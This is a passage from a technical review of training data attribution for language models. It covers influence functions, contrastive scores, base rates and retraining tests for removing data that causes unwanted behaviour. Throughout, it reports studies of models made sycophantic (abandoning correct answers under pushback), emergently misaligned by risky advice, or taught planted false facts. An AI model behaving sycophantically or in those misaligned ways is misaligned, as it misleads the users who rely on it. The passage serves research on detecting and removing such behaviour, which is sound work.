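Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, reduced a behaviour more by reversing preference labels than they could have by deleting the data. They trained a model on 125,000 preference pairs in which a large model had written every accepted response and a small model every rejected one, and measured how often the trained model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The rate was about 12% before this training, 35% after training with the original labels, and 0.6%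 after training with reversed labels. Deleting all the pairs could only have brought the rate back to 12%. Goodfire's ranking did not help with this behaviour, even when Blank and colleagues removed 60,000 pairs. *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports similar failures of probes and other methods on many broad behaviours.

### What the comparison with other rankings tests

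Goodfire compared its ranking with one from LESS, a gradient method that the researchers adapted to DPO, and one from a language model that graded the toxicity of both responses in each pair.

Goodfire's probe reduced the harmful behaviour most when 30,000 pairs were removed, but both alternatives did better when the fewest pairs were removed.

The probe method was much cheaper, however. Ranking the whole dataset took 12 hours on one H100 graphics processor and cost about $30, compared with 128 hours and about $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the language model. The $30 does not include building the probe. To find the 150 prompts, Goodfire started with 8,000 and generated 100 replies to each from each of the two versions of the model, both with and without a formatting instruction, which made 3.2 million replies to generate and grade. The gradient method also depends on this work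 because it used the same 150 prompts.

All three rankings compare the accepted response with the rejected one. The DPO gradient depends on both, and the language model's ranking uses the difference between their toxicity grades. The probe's lead shows that activations worked better than the two alternatives for large removals. It doesn't show that the contrast helped, because Goodfire did not rank the pairs by their accepted responses alone. Such a ranking would probably include many pairs in which both responses comply, and these do little to teach the model to comply instead of refusing.

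The method also needs an earlier model that behaved well and a known fault to look for. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a follow-up from 2026, describes a way to look for faults before training. It passes preference pairs through a model and uses the concepts active inside the model to predict which behaviours DPO will strengthen. The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in what models learned. Goodfire found that DPO on a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs would teach the model to invent web links and to praise users for nonsensical ideas about physics. Even after finding the responsible data, Goodfire only partly prevented these two behaviours.

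### The model's usual reply as the reference

Kowal and colleagues also work with activations, but they place the contrast in the training example. Researchers usually obtain a direction v for a trait such as "evil" by subtracting the average activations for responses without the trait from the average for responses with it, so v can also include other features that differ between the two sets.

Their main method, Concept Influence, uses the activation along v as its target quantity. Two simpler methods skip the gradients:

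- **Vector Filter:** vᵀa(x, y)
- **Projection Difference:** vᵀ[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

In these formulas, a stands for the activations, x is the training prompt, y is the training response, and y′ is the reply the model would give to x before training. Vector Filter measures how strongly the training response expresses the trait. Projection Difference measures how much more strongly the training response expresses it than the model's own reply does.

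Some invented numbers for flattery show why this matters:

| Training example | Training response | Model's own reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery about a user's poem | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Flattery about a user's wrong sum | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Vector Filter ranks the poem first, even though this model already flatters poets and training on that example would change little. Projection Difference ranks the wrong sum first, because the training data there differs from what the model already does.

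Gradient methods make this correction automatically. If the model already gives the training text a high probability, the gradient tends to be small. More precisely, the average of ∇log p(y′ | x) over the replies that the model itself would write is zero:

Σ p(y′ | x) ∇log p(y′ | x) = Σ ∇p(y′ | x) = ∇1 = 0.

Because the probabilities of all possible replies always add up to one, the average gradient of the model's own replies is zero, and subtracting it would change nothing. The average activation is generally not zero, so a method that uses activations has to subtract the average explicitly.

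Kowal and colleagues derive Projection Difference as an approximation to Concept Influence. They replace the Hessian and one other matrix with the identity, and the loss gradient with the gap in activations. These are large simplifications, so retraining is needed to test whether the scores are useful.

The subtraction removes much of what the prompt contributes, along with the model's habits of style and length. Other differences between the training response and the model's reply still affect the score if they change the activation along v. For example, if the "evil" direction partly reflects bluntness, a blunt but harmless training response could score high. Differences that do not change the activation along v affect neither method's score.

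### Speed and retraining results

Kowal and colleagues timed the methods on 1,000 training examples.

| Method | Time | Speed relative to influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| Vector Filter | 57 seconds | 20.4 times as fast |
| Projection Difference | 142 seconds | 8.2 times as fast |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | About the same |
| Influence functions | 1,161 seconds | – |

Projection Difference takes longer than Vector Filter because the model has to write its own reply to every training prompt. The times for the two gradient methods exclude computing the inverse Hessian, so the real difference between the gradient methods and the other two is larger.

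In the retraining tests by Kowal and colleagues, half the training examples were harmful, a share that ordinary data rarely reaches. For the trait "evil", both fast methods beat influence functions when the training data resembled the test questions, as with bad medical advice and extreme opinions. When the data was mathematics solutions with deliberate mistakes, which were unlike the test questions, Vector Filter failed to find the examples that made the model more "evil". Projection Difference could still find them, but it was generally less reliable than the gradient methods on such data.

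Projection Difference was the best method for flattery on the medical and opinion datasets. Kowal and colleagues suggest that the subtraction helped because the original model already had a flattery score of about 5 out of 100. Subtracting identifies the examples that would increase flattery, rather than those that merely match what the model already does.

The subtraction gave no such advantage on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations. The researchers kept only the examples each method ranked as safest and trained Qwen2-7B on them. Vector Filter did best. Training on its safest 5% gave an "evil" score of 0.8, compared with 2.3 for the full dataset and 0.5 before training. The model followed instructions as well as one trained on the full dataset.

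Comparing Vector Filter with Projection Difference isolates the effect of the contrast better than any other experiment here, because the two methods use the same direction and training activations. The results are mixed, possibly because the toxic conversations in OpenAssistant are openly toxic, so their activations are easy to recognise without a reference. A wrong mathematics solution contains almost nothing that looks "evil", and differences between the problems may dominate the scores until the model's own solution to the same problem is subtracted. Kowal and colleagues did not test this explanation.

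Concept Influence's advantage over ordinary influence functions has a different source, because the two methods differ only in their target. In one example, the model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions linked the reply to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence linked it to data about conspiracy theories and crime. The contrast between the two sets that define v may explain part of this advantage, and measuring activations instead of word probabilities may explain the rest. No experiment has separated these two effects.

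## Three base rates that change what a score means

"Base rate" can refer to three quantities here, each of which changes what a high score means. The *general probability* of an output is how likely the model is to write it for reasons such as topic, fluency and the popularity of a name. *Prevalence* is the proportion of training examples that are the kind a developer wants to find. The *background rate* is how often the behaviour occurs in a model trained without the suspected data. A contrastive measure corrects only for general probability, and only for the part of it that the undesired output and the reference share.

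### General probability

Researchers who test whether language models know grammar have the same problem. "Cordelia went to the store herself" is grammatical and "He went to the store herself" is not, but a model could reasonably assign the second a higher probability because "he" is far more common than "Cordelia". Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) make this point in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*. In about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, they found that the log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were positively correlated. The correlation generally weakened as the sentences became less similar in meaning, because they had less in common for a comparison to cancel out.

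*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) tested the effect of word frequency by rebuilding the BLiMP sentence pairs with common, rare and very rare words, keeping the frequencies similar within each pair. From the most common words to the rarest, the log probability of the grammatical sentences fell by an average of 2.58 per word (a factor of about 13 in natural logarithms), but the models' accuracy at choosing the grammatical sentence fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. The largest losses were in pairs that depend on knowledge of a particular word, such as whether a rare verb can take an object.

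Rarity cancels in these pairs because both sentences have it, but it does not cancel when the reference contains a rarer name than the error. Suppose that 4,000 training summaries begin with "England" and 40 with "Iceland", and that the model writes "England" for an article about Iceland. A model that ignored the article and reproduced only these counts would give "England" 100 times the probability of "Iceland", a gap of 4.6 in log probability. The contrastive target includes this gap. Deleting one accurate summary about England narrows it by about 1/4,000, so each of these summaries gets a small positive score. Because there are 4,000 of them, noise can lift some above the corrupted examples.

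Language models' wrong answers are often more popular than the right ones. In *Popular but Wrong* (2025), Ni, Bi and colleagues asked models to name film directors, song performers and the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page on the person or place. Between roughly 40% and 70% of the wrong answers were more popular than the right one. For birthplaces, the median popularity of ChatGPT's wrong answers was 186, compared with 75 for the correct ones. For film directors, the wrong answers had the lower median, 5 compared with 21, so the correct answer isn't always the rarer name. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports that the rate of false answers rises linearly with the logarithm of how much more common the competing knowledge is.

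The planted-name test does not cover this problem well. Ladhak and colleagues replaced only names that occur often in the training data, so their corrections always restored a frequent name.

A reference with the same number of tokens as the error avoids the bias from extra tokens, although rare names are harder to match because models tend to split them into more tokens. If the reference is also about as common as the error, the model's general preference for one name over the other is close to zero. But when the correct name is rare, no correct reference can match the frequency of a common wrong name. The developer could compare "England" with an equally common wrong name, such as "Germany", but that would explain why the model chose England over Germany, not why it chose England over Iceland.

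Another option is to measure the general preference and subtract it. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, did something similar to choose between answers in multiple-choice tests, by adjusting each answer for how likely it was in the context of the task before the model saw the particular question. For attribution, the target quantity would be

**[log p(England | article) − log p(Iceland | article)] − [log p(England | neutral prompt) − log p(Iceland | neutral prompt)].**

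In the example, both brackets equal 4.6, so the target is zero. An accurate summary about England that raises both brackets equally also gets a score of zero. The second bracket has to come from the model. Subtracting the logarithm of each name's frequency in the training data would not change the scores, because those frequencies are fixed and have no gradient. Holtzman and colleagues did not score training data, so this target is untested for attribution.

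### Prevalence

When the responsible examples are rare, most of the examples a score flags can be wrong, even if general probability doesn't affect the score. Suppose that 600 of 100,000 training examples are responsible for an error, a prevalence of 0.6%, and that a cutoff on the score flags 90% of them and 5% of the rest. The cutoff flags 540 examples correctly and 4,970 wrongly, so its precision is 540 / 5,510, or about 10%.

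The table compares this case with two others. It assumes the score has only two levels, flagged and unflagged, with random order within each level.

| Prevalence | Share of other examples flagged | Right | Wrong | Precision | auROC | auPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 5% | 540 | 4,970 | 9.8% | 92.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.6% | 0.5% | 540 | 497 | 52.1% | 94.8% | 47.1% |
| 50% | 5% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 94.7% | 92.5% | 92.0% |

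The calculation is simpler with odds:

**odds that a flagged example is responsible = odds before flagging × (share of responsible examples flagged / share of others flagged).**

In the first row, the odds before flagging are 600 to 99,400, or 0.006. The flag multiplies them by 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, which gives 0.11. In the last row, the odds rise from 1 to 18. The score separates the two kinds of example equally well in both cases.

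A cutoff that works well on a balanced test set will therefore flag far too many examples in ordinary data. At a prevalence of 0.6%, a cutoff that catches 90% of the responsible examples can flag only about 0.54% of the others if precision is to reach 50%. Zero is a particularly poor cutoff for a contrastive score, even though a positive score nominally marks an example that favours the error. If noise pushes half of the irrelevant examples above zero, this cutoff flags at least 49,700 of them, and precision is about 1.2%.

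The right cutoff also depends on what the developer plans to do with the list. At a precision of 10%, someone reading the flagged examples finds a responsible one in about every ten, compared with one in 167 when reading at random. Deleting the whole list removes 5% of the good data, which may be acceptable in a large dataset. But a precision of 10% would be far too low for blaming the people who wrote the examples. The prevalence in real data is usually unknown, but the developer can estimate precision directly by checking a random sample of the flagged examples by hand.

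Prevalence also explains why auROC and auPR can differ so much. The auROC does not depend on how many responsible examples there are, so it is 92.5% in both the first and last rows. From the first row to the second, auROC rises by little more than two points while auPR rises from 9% to 47%, so a reader who saw only the auROC would miss most of the improvement. The London and Belfast test had almost the same prevalence as this example. In that test, the method of Ladhak and colleagues, without the contrast or the classifier, had an auROC of 92.7% but an auPR of 17.7%.

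Results from test sets that are half bad data need the most care. At a prevalence of one half, cutting false flags from 5% to 0.5% raises precision from 94.7% to 99.4%, a gain that a small experiment could easily miss. At a prevalence of 0.6%, the same change raises precision fivefold. The small gain at one half may partly explain why the experiments by Kowal and colleagues, in which half the examples were harmful, found no consistent benefit from the contrast.

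Researchers who search only a sample can avoid the problem by keeping relevant sentences as common in the sample as in the full collection. Sindlinger and colleagues did this for grammar, drawing a sample of five million sentences. For facts, they would have needed a different sample for each fact, so they instead added all the relevant sentences to one fixed sample of five million. This makes relevant sentences more common than in the full collection, so the precision for facts is probably higher than it would be in a full search.

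Using a contrastive measure does not correct for prevalence, because it does not change how many training examples are responsible for the output. It can only reduce the share of non-responsible examples that score high. That share also depends on what else is in the dataset, such as the safe refusals that caused errors in the attribution methods tested by Jiao and colleagues.

### The background rate

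Suppose now that the developer has found every suspected example. How much of the behaviour would disappear without them? Let P₁ be the rate of the behaviour in a model trained on all the data, and P₀ the rate in a model trained in the same way without the suspected examples. The *excess fraction* is

**(P₁ − P₀) / P₁.**

If a model gives harmful answers to 40% of test prompts when trained on the suspected examples and 36% when trained without them, the excess fraction is 0.04 / 0.40, or 10%. Deleting all the suspected examples would still leave a rate of 36%, no matter how well a score ranked them.

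Neither measure reveals P₀. Both use gradients from one trained model, and the contrast compares two outputs of that model, not two models. A harmful answer may be twice as probable as the reference whether P₀ is zero or 36%. The dependable way to find P₀ is to train a model without the suspected data, because predicting it by adding up the scores of all the suspected examples becomes unreliable for large groups. When the suspected data makes up the whole last training stage, the model from before that stage is already a model trained without it. In the experiment by Blank and colleagues, the model abandoned correct answers about 12% of the time before preference training and 35% afterwards, an excess fraction of about 66%.

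The background rate can vary greatly from one set of prompts to another. When Pan and colleagues trained Llama only on harmless conversations, it gave unsafe replies to 66.7% of the ToxicChat prompts and none of the XSTest-Response prompts. When they trained it on all the data, the rates were 93.3% and 50%, so the excess fractions are about 29% and 100%. These figures are approximate because the tests were small and because the harmless-only training set also lacked the safe replies to unsafe prompts, whereas a clean comparison would remove only the suspected examples.

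Small differences take many samples to detect. For a gap between 40% and 36% to be twice its standard error, each model has to answer about 1,200 independent prompts. This estimate leaves out variation between training runs, which can be measured only by repeating the training.

### The probability of necessity

Without further assumptions, an excess fraction of 10% does not mean that one in ten harmful answers happened because of the data. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) gives the example of Alice, who took a drug for three years and developed diabetes. Knowing the drug's effect on people in general is not enough to determine whether Alice herself would have stayed healthy without it.

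Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study the *probability of necessity*: given that both the suspected cause and the outcome occurred, how likely is it that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause? Here the cause is the suspected data and the outcome is a harmful answer. They show that the probability of necessity equals the excess fraction under two assumptions:

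- *Exogeneity* means that nothing else influences both the presence of the cause and the outcome. A retraining experiment meets this condition if the two models differ only in the suspected data.
- *Monotonicity* means that the cause never prevents the outcome. There must be no prompt that the model answers harmfully without the data but harmlessly with it.

Monotonicity is doubtful for language models, because retraining usually changes some answers in each direction. Without it, the excess fraction is only a lower bound:

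**max(0, P₁ − P₀) / P₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(P₁, 1 − P₀) / P₁.**

If a model gives harmful answers to 40 of 100 prompts when trained with the data and to 36 when trained without it, the probability of necessity can be anywhere from 10% to 100%. It is 10% if the 36 prompts are all among the 40, because only four of the 40 harmful answers then depend on the data. It is 100% if the two groups of prompts do not overlap, because all 40 harmful answers then depend on the data, which also prevents harmful answers to the other 36.

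Galhotra and Halpern (2024), in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, get a single value for the probability of necessity by replacing monotonicity with independence. If knowing the outcome with the data doesn't help predict the outcome without it, 36% of the 40 harmful answers would have occurred anyway, so the probability of necessity is 1 − P₀, or 64%. They consider the assumption reasonable when we can observe everything else that directly affects the outcome. The prompt is one such influence, so their formula averages 1 − P₀ over prompts, weighting each prompt by the number of harmful answers it produced.

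This can change the result a lot. Suppose half the prompts are difficult and produce harmful answers 75% of the time with the data and 70% without it, while the other half are easy, with rates of 5% and 2%. The overall rates are still 40% and 36%. But difficult prompts produce 94% of the harmful answers, and the probability of necessity falls to about 34% (0.94 × 0.30 + 0.06 × 0.98).

We can check these assumptions with the grammar experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues, because both of their models were tested on the same sentence pairs. The outcome is a correct preference, and the suspected cause is the set of sentences the filter selected. The figures below follow from the accuracies and pair counts for their largest training set.

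| Phenomenon | Excess fraction | Correct preferences lost without the data | 1 − P₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 6.9% | 7.0% | 8.7% |
| Wh-islands | 24.2% | 32.5% | 55.5% |
| Negative polarity items | 37.2% | 38.4% | 46.0% |
| Reflexives | 33.5% | 47.2% | 50.1% |

For quantifiers and negative polarity items, the excess fraction is almost the same as the measured loss, so monotonicity nearly holds. It fails for reflexives. Of 1,000 pairs, 354 changed from right to wrong without the data, but accuracy fell by only 25.1 percentage points, so about 103 pairs must have changed from wrong to right. We would expect this if the model trained without the data was mostly guessing, and its accuracy of 49.9% is consistent with that. Some of the changes may also be noise, because each model was trained only once and the two saw their training data in different orders.

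Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held someone responsible only when the risk with the cause was more than twice the risk without it. If there is no confounding, a ratio above two guarantees that the probability of necessity is above one half, even if monotonicity fails. With a background rate of 36%, the rate with the data would have to exceed 72% to meet this standard.

### Redundant examples

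When many examples teach the same thing, each may have a low score even if the excess fraction is large. Suppose that 100 corrupted summaries teach the model to write "China" and 50 correct ones teach it to write "England", and that the model writes each word in proportion to these counts. The odds of the error are 2 to 1. Deleting one corrupted summary lowers them to 1.98 to 1, a change of only 0.01 in log odds. Adding up the 100 separate effects gives a change of about 1 in log odds, which would lower the odds to 0.74 to 1, but deleting all the corrupted summaries would actually eliminate the error.

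*Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) calls this kind of gap between the sum and the true effect "amplification". In the extreme case, one example is enough to teach the behaviour and the others add nothing. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves, for a simple model of this case, that the leave-one-out effect of every example is exactly zero, so the ranking is arbitrary. The paper also considers the *Shapley value*, which averages what an example adds over every order in which the examples could arrive. Each of 100 interchangeable examples then gets one hundredth of the credit. Their total is correct, but an unrelated example with a modest effect of its own can still rank above all of them.

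Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured redundancy by training 1,000 copies of a small language model, each on a random half of 1,500 questions with answers. Some of the questions appeared five times with nearly identical answers. Training on a unique example lowered the model's loss on it by 1.41 on average, compared with 0.50 for an example with near-copies. Yet the model reproduced answers with near-copies about five times as closely as unique answers, by a standard measure of text overlap, so individual effects made the texts it had memorised best look the least important.

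In the same experiment, the largest influence on the model's answer was about nine times the second largest for unique examples, but only 1.3 times for examples with near-copies. Top influences of similar size may therefore be a sign that several examples together caused the answer. A developer can group similar examples and test them together.

Standard influence scores cannot detect redundancy, because they estimate a group's effect by summing its members' scores. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for each pair of examples that depends on whether the two change the target in similar ways. In six tests on small models, this predicted the effect of retraining without a group much better than the plain sum did. A contrast does not solve the problem, because 100 summaries that all favour "China" over "England" are just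 as redundant when the target is the gap between the two.

Retraining with one example removed does not solve the problem either. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) shows that leave-one-out effects are real in a small network but so small that they become visible only across a very large number of training runs. Removing the whole suspected group is more informative.

Redundancy can also come from data outside that group or from an earlier stage of training. If either produces the same behaviour, P₀ remains high and the excess fraction is small. This is one way a behaviour can persist after filtering. The suspected examples might still be enough to produce the behaviour without the other sources. To test this, the developer has to remove those sources too.

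The table sets the three rates against the two measures.

| Base rate | Production-only measure | Contrastive measure | How to correct for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General probability of the output | Remains in the score | Cancels as far as both outputs share it | Use a close reference of similar length and frequency, or try subtracting the gap on a neutral prompt |
| Prevalence of responsible examples | No correction | No correction, but fewer false flags raise precision | Test at the true prevalence and check a sample of the flagged examples |
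| Background rate of the behaviour | Not measured | Not measured | Train a model without the suspected data |

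## What happens when the top-ranked data is removed

Deleting high-scoring examples may change nothing, because other examples can teach the same behavior and the model may often produce it even without the deleted ones. Only retraining without the top-ranked examples can show whether a ranking helps repair a model.

### How to run the test

A fair test has six steps:

1. Delete a fixed number of top-ranked examples.
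2. Train again from the same starting model, with the same settings.
3. Measure the behaviour on prompts that played no part in the ranking.
4. Repeat the procedure after deleting the same number of examples at random.
5. Train several models for each condition, with different random seeds.
6. Check that the new model has kept its other abilities.

Without a random-removal control, even a meaningless ranking can look useful, because deleting any data can weaken a behaviour. In one experiment in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee deleted a random half of a training set, and the share of misaligned answers fell from 18.7% to 13.9%.

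Deletion also shortens training, because the model takes fewer steps to go through a smaller dataset. In their study of bad career advice, Paulo and colleagues repeated some of the remaining examples to restore the original number of training steps, and the results hardly changed. They trained 12 models for each filter, combining four random initialisations with three orderings of the data. They also built a ranking from only half of their 44 test questions and measured misalignment on all 44. Filtering worked about as well as before, which suggests that the ranking did not depend on the particular questions used to build it.

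Checking the retrained model's other abilities can show that removing data weakened more than the target behaviour. In one run, Rosser and Lee removed the documents that seemed most responsible for a model's habit of citing ethical theories, and the habit became much weaker. But the retrained model had barely learned to act as an assistant, and it scored like the untrained model on every other behaviour too.

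Few studies follow all six steps, partly because doing so takes a lot of time and money. Rosser and Lee spent more of both on retraining than on all their attribution methods.

### A test with known bad data

Before studying ordinary training data, Rosser and Lee tried their methods on a case with a known answer. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the mixture caused emergent misalignment, while training on the harmless half alone did not. A good ranking should therefore be able to remove the behaviour. They compared four ways of ranking the examples:

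- EK-FAC estimated each example's influence on the model's behaviour for a set of target prompts. Rosser and Lee mention no reference output, so this measure appears to be production-only.
- The activation method measured how fine-tuning had changed the model's activations on prompts that bring out the behaviour. It then looked for training examples on which the activations had changed in a similar way. This compares two models on the same text, not two outputs of one model.
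- The probe was a simple classifier of activations. A larger model wrote responses that showed the behaviour strongly and others that showed its opposite, and the probe learned to tell them apart. This is a contrast between two sets of outputs.
- The judge was a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which read each training example and graded it from −5 to 5. It made no use of the trained model.

Each method chose 6,000 examples to delete.

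| Examples deleted | Bad examples deleted | Bad examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| Random half | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation method | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0.00% |
| All the bad examples | 6,000 | 0 | 0.00% |

EK-FAC did only 1.8 percentage points better than random removal. Each model answered eight questions 100 times, so this gap is about one standard error, even before counting variation between training runs.

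The activation method found 191 fewer bad examples than EK-FAC, but removing its top-ranked data left half as much misalignment as removing EK-FAC's. The bad examples it found may have contributed more to the misalignment, which a count does not measure.

The contrastive probe also did much better than EK-FAC. But it used activations instead of gradients, and responses from another model instead of the target prompts, so the contrast may explain little of its success. The judge did best, probably because risky financial advice is easy to recognise by reading. The test is also easier than most real searches, since half the examples were bad.

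### Seven behaviours of an ordinary chatbot

Rosser and Lee then studied behaviours that nobody had planted. They started from a version of OLMo 3 7B that had completed *mid-training*, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. This stage uses 100 billion tokens, with a large share of mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning. They fine-tuned the model on about 25,000 examples, or 1% of OLMo's own fine-tuning data. They used LoRA, which saves computation by training only a small set of added parameters.

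They chose seven behaviours that were more common after fine-tuning than before:

- using bold type and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical theories
- leaning towards liberal politics
- giving answers favourable to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else

For each behaviour, the top 10% of examples as ranked by each method were deleted, and later the top 25%. The model was then retrained and given 100 test questions. For most behaviours, no method did reliably better than random removal. Refusal was the clear exception, with the probe and the judge working best.

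Most surprisingly, the retrained models told users that their feelings were valid as often as before. Each method had deleted 2,500 documents, while only about 50 documents in the full dataset (0.2%) used "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern".

For the habit of presenting both sides, Rosser and Lee also deleted larger and larger shares of the data, following the judge's ranking. The behaviour declined only as fast as it did when they deleted documents at random.

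Rosser and Lee also trained models only on coding problems, or only on science and reasoning problems. Most of the behaviours still appeared, even though this data contains little about politics or feelings. Bold type and comments about valid feelings were less common than after the full training, and refusal did not increase. When they supplemented the coding problems with the 25% of documents that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal, refusal returned. This is good evidence that those documents teach the model to refuse.

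In a last experiment, they left the documents in place and removed all the asterisks that mark bold type. The share of answers with bold type did not fall. This measure counts an answer with one bold word the same as an answer full of bold words, so it could miss a partial effect. It also depends on the test questions and the prompt format, which both affect how often the starting model uses bold type.

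### Why filtering had so little effect

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. The model may learn these behaviours from small effects spread over nearly all the fine-tuning data, so that no subset of documents is responsible. Or it may have learned them before fine-tuning, as parts of an assistant's character that almost any fine-tuning data brings out. Both could be true if thousands of unrelated examples each push the model slightly towards that character.

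Several tests support the second explanation for most of the behaviours. The mid-training data already included a collection of instructions and answers from which OLMo's developers later drew fine-tuning data. Rosser and Lee also made the mid-trained model begin its reasoning with "Okay,", which encourages it to respond as an assistant. This alone moved its scores closer to the fine-tuned model's and eliminated the difference for some behaviours, but refusal did not increase.

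In another test, researchers cut off the fine-tuned model's answers just before the behaviour appeared and let the mid-trained model continue them. For most behaviours, the mid-trained model did the same as the fine-tuned one. The exceptions were refusal and comments about valid feelings, so fine-tuning seems to have taught the model these two.

Some behaviours have a high background rate, meaning they are common even in models trained without the suspected data. A model trained only on coding problems is close to such a model, and it still presents both sides and leans liberal. Removing the top-ranked data can therefore do little to reduce these behaviours, and a better reference output would not change that.

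But the background rate does not explain everything, because fine-tuning apparently taught the model both to refuse and to call feelings valid, yet filtering affected only refusal. Rosser and Lee also fine-tuned a model that had not been through mid-training, for four times as long. Filtering worked somewhat better on this model, especially for comments about feelings, but still less well than they had expected.

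Only 49% of the fine-tuned model's answers in this experiment counted as usable answers from an assistant, compared with 98% for the published OLMo model, so some of the measured behaviour may reflect how well each model had learned to hold a conversation. The experiment is also weak evidence about filtering pretraining data, because it changed only the last stage of training. Goodfire's more successful filtering of preference data dealt with a fault that the earlier model did not have.

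### Which bad examples matter

In the study by Paulo and colleagues, OLMo 3 7B gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before it trained on bad advice, so the background rate of misalignment was low. Even so, removing the most influential 20% of the examples lowered misalignment only from about 45% to 40%.

The reduction is small because the data is highly redundant. Training on a random 5% of the examples (295 of 5,900) produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of them. Deleting 20% still left 4,720 examples, 16 times as many as in that random sample.

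Training on small subsets reveals differences between examples that redundancy otherwise hides. Paulo and colleagues sorted the examples by influence, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a separate model on each. The most influential group produced about 20 percentage points more misalignment than a random tenth of the data, and the least influential group about 20 points less. Misalignment fell fairly steadily from the most to the least influential group, so the scores are informative across the whole dataset, not only at the top and bottom.

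In one of the ten most influential examples, a digital strategist asks about marketing courses, and the reply tells them to avoid any formal education and post on social media at random. One of the ten least influential replies recommends a beginner's course to an engineer with 14 years of experience, which is unhelpful but could pass for an honest mistake. Influence was moderately related to how wrong and how overconfident the advice was. But when Paulo and colleagues selected examples by a language model's grades for these and similar qualities, the misalignment rate changed less than when they selected by influence.

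The ranking also depends on the model. Rankings from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, but rankings from different models were sometimes negatively correlated for career advice. OLMo's own scores worked best for filtering OLMo's data, so a developer should normally calculate the scores on the model that needs repair.

### Finding bad data and changing the model

The method that best detects bad data is not always the best for choosing what to delete. The chatbot experiments by Pan and colleagues showed this, and Paulo and colleagues found the same with an equal mixture of good and bad advice. Wildguard told the two apart almost perfectly, with an auROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. But removing the top 20% of examples ranked by EK-FAC reduced misalignment slightly more than removing the top 20% ranked by Wildguard.

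Jiao and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their test with changed names. They collected the questions to which the model gave a planted false answer, deleted the ten top-ranked examples for each name and trained again. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Ranking method | Relevant examples found in the top 50 | Planted false answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled gradients | 62.6% | 1.0% |
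| Hidden-state similarity | 62.5% | 20.2% |
| LESS | 49.1% | 23.0% |
| BM25 | 31.3% | 27.3% |
| Unscaled gradients | 22.6% | 32.5% |

Methods that found more relevant examples generally also removed more false answers. But the first two methods found the same share of relevant examples and had very different effects. They probably ranked different examples first, which would fit the low agreement Schoenegger and Roth measured between gradients and hidden states.

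On an older collection of true facts, detection was an even poorer guide to the effect of removal. BM25 found 86.6% of the supporting examples in its top 50, and LESS found only 3.6%. But the model still answered 39.3% of the questions correctly after BM25's top ten examples were deleted, and only 29.3% after LESS's were. LESS's examples had contributed more to the answers, even though few of them stated the fact.

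These retraining figures have no control in which randomly chosen data was removed. For the false facts, Jiao and colleagues tested only questions that the model had answered falsely in all five attempts, so the rate of false answers before deletion was 100%. Some of those answers would probably have changed after any retraining, so we can't tell from the table how much of the change is due to the ranking.

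In one of Jiao and colleagues' safety experiments, hidden-state similarity identified the unsafe examples almost perfectly, with an auPR of 98%. When they deleted the 30 examples it ranked highest, nearly all of which must have been unsafe, the share of unsafe replies rose from 60% to 74%. Removing unsafe examples is unlikely to make a model that much less safe. The rise more likely reflects chance differences between training runs, and differences of that size could also make a method appear to succeed.

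Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had already raised doubts about influence functions for language models in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They hid 20 harmful examples among harmless ones and checked whether the top-ranked training example for each harmful reply was itself harmful. For Llama 2, a plain gradient product was right 95% of the time when half of the data was harmful. When only 8% was harmful, it was right 0.1% of the time, compared with 8% for a random guess. Hidden-state similarity was right about 98% of the time in both cases.

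A result so far below chance means that the method consistently preferred harmless examples. A likely reason is that Li and colleagues did not scale the gradients, so a few harmless examples with large gradients could dominate the rankings. They themselves suggest three causes:

- The small number λ that makes the Hessian invertible can outweigh the Hessian itself, and the influence function then reduces to a plain gradient product.
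- Fine-tuning may stop before the model reaches a minimum.
- Changes in parameters may not track changes in behaviour. Harmful fine-tuning made the model comply with about 91% of harmful requests, while harmless fine-tuning had almost no effect, yet the parameters moved the same distance in both cases.

The third argument is weaker than it looks, because an influence function depends on the direction of the parameter shift as well as its length, and two shifts of equal length can have opposite effects on an output. Li and colleagues also did not retrain with any examples removed, so their experiment shows poor detection but does not test removal.

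### Rewriting responses instead of deleting them

A high-scoring example may be a good place to intervene even if deleting it achieves little. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this with *abstention*, declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They measured the average log probability of 300 replies such as "I cannot determine which jersey design is the most iconic". This measure is production-only, but its target is the output the researchers want rather than the one they want to prevent.

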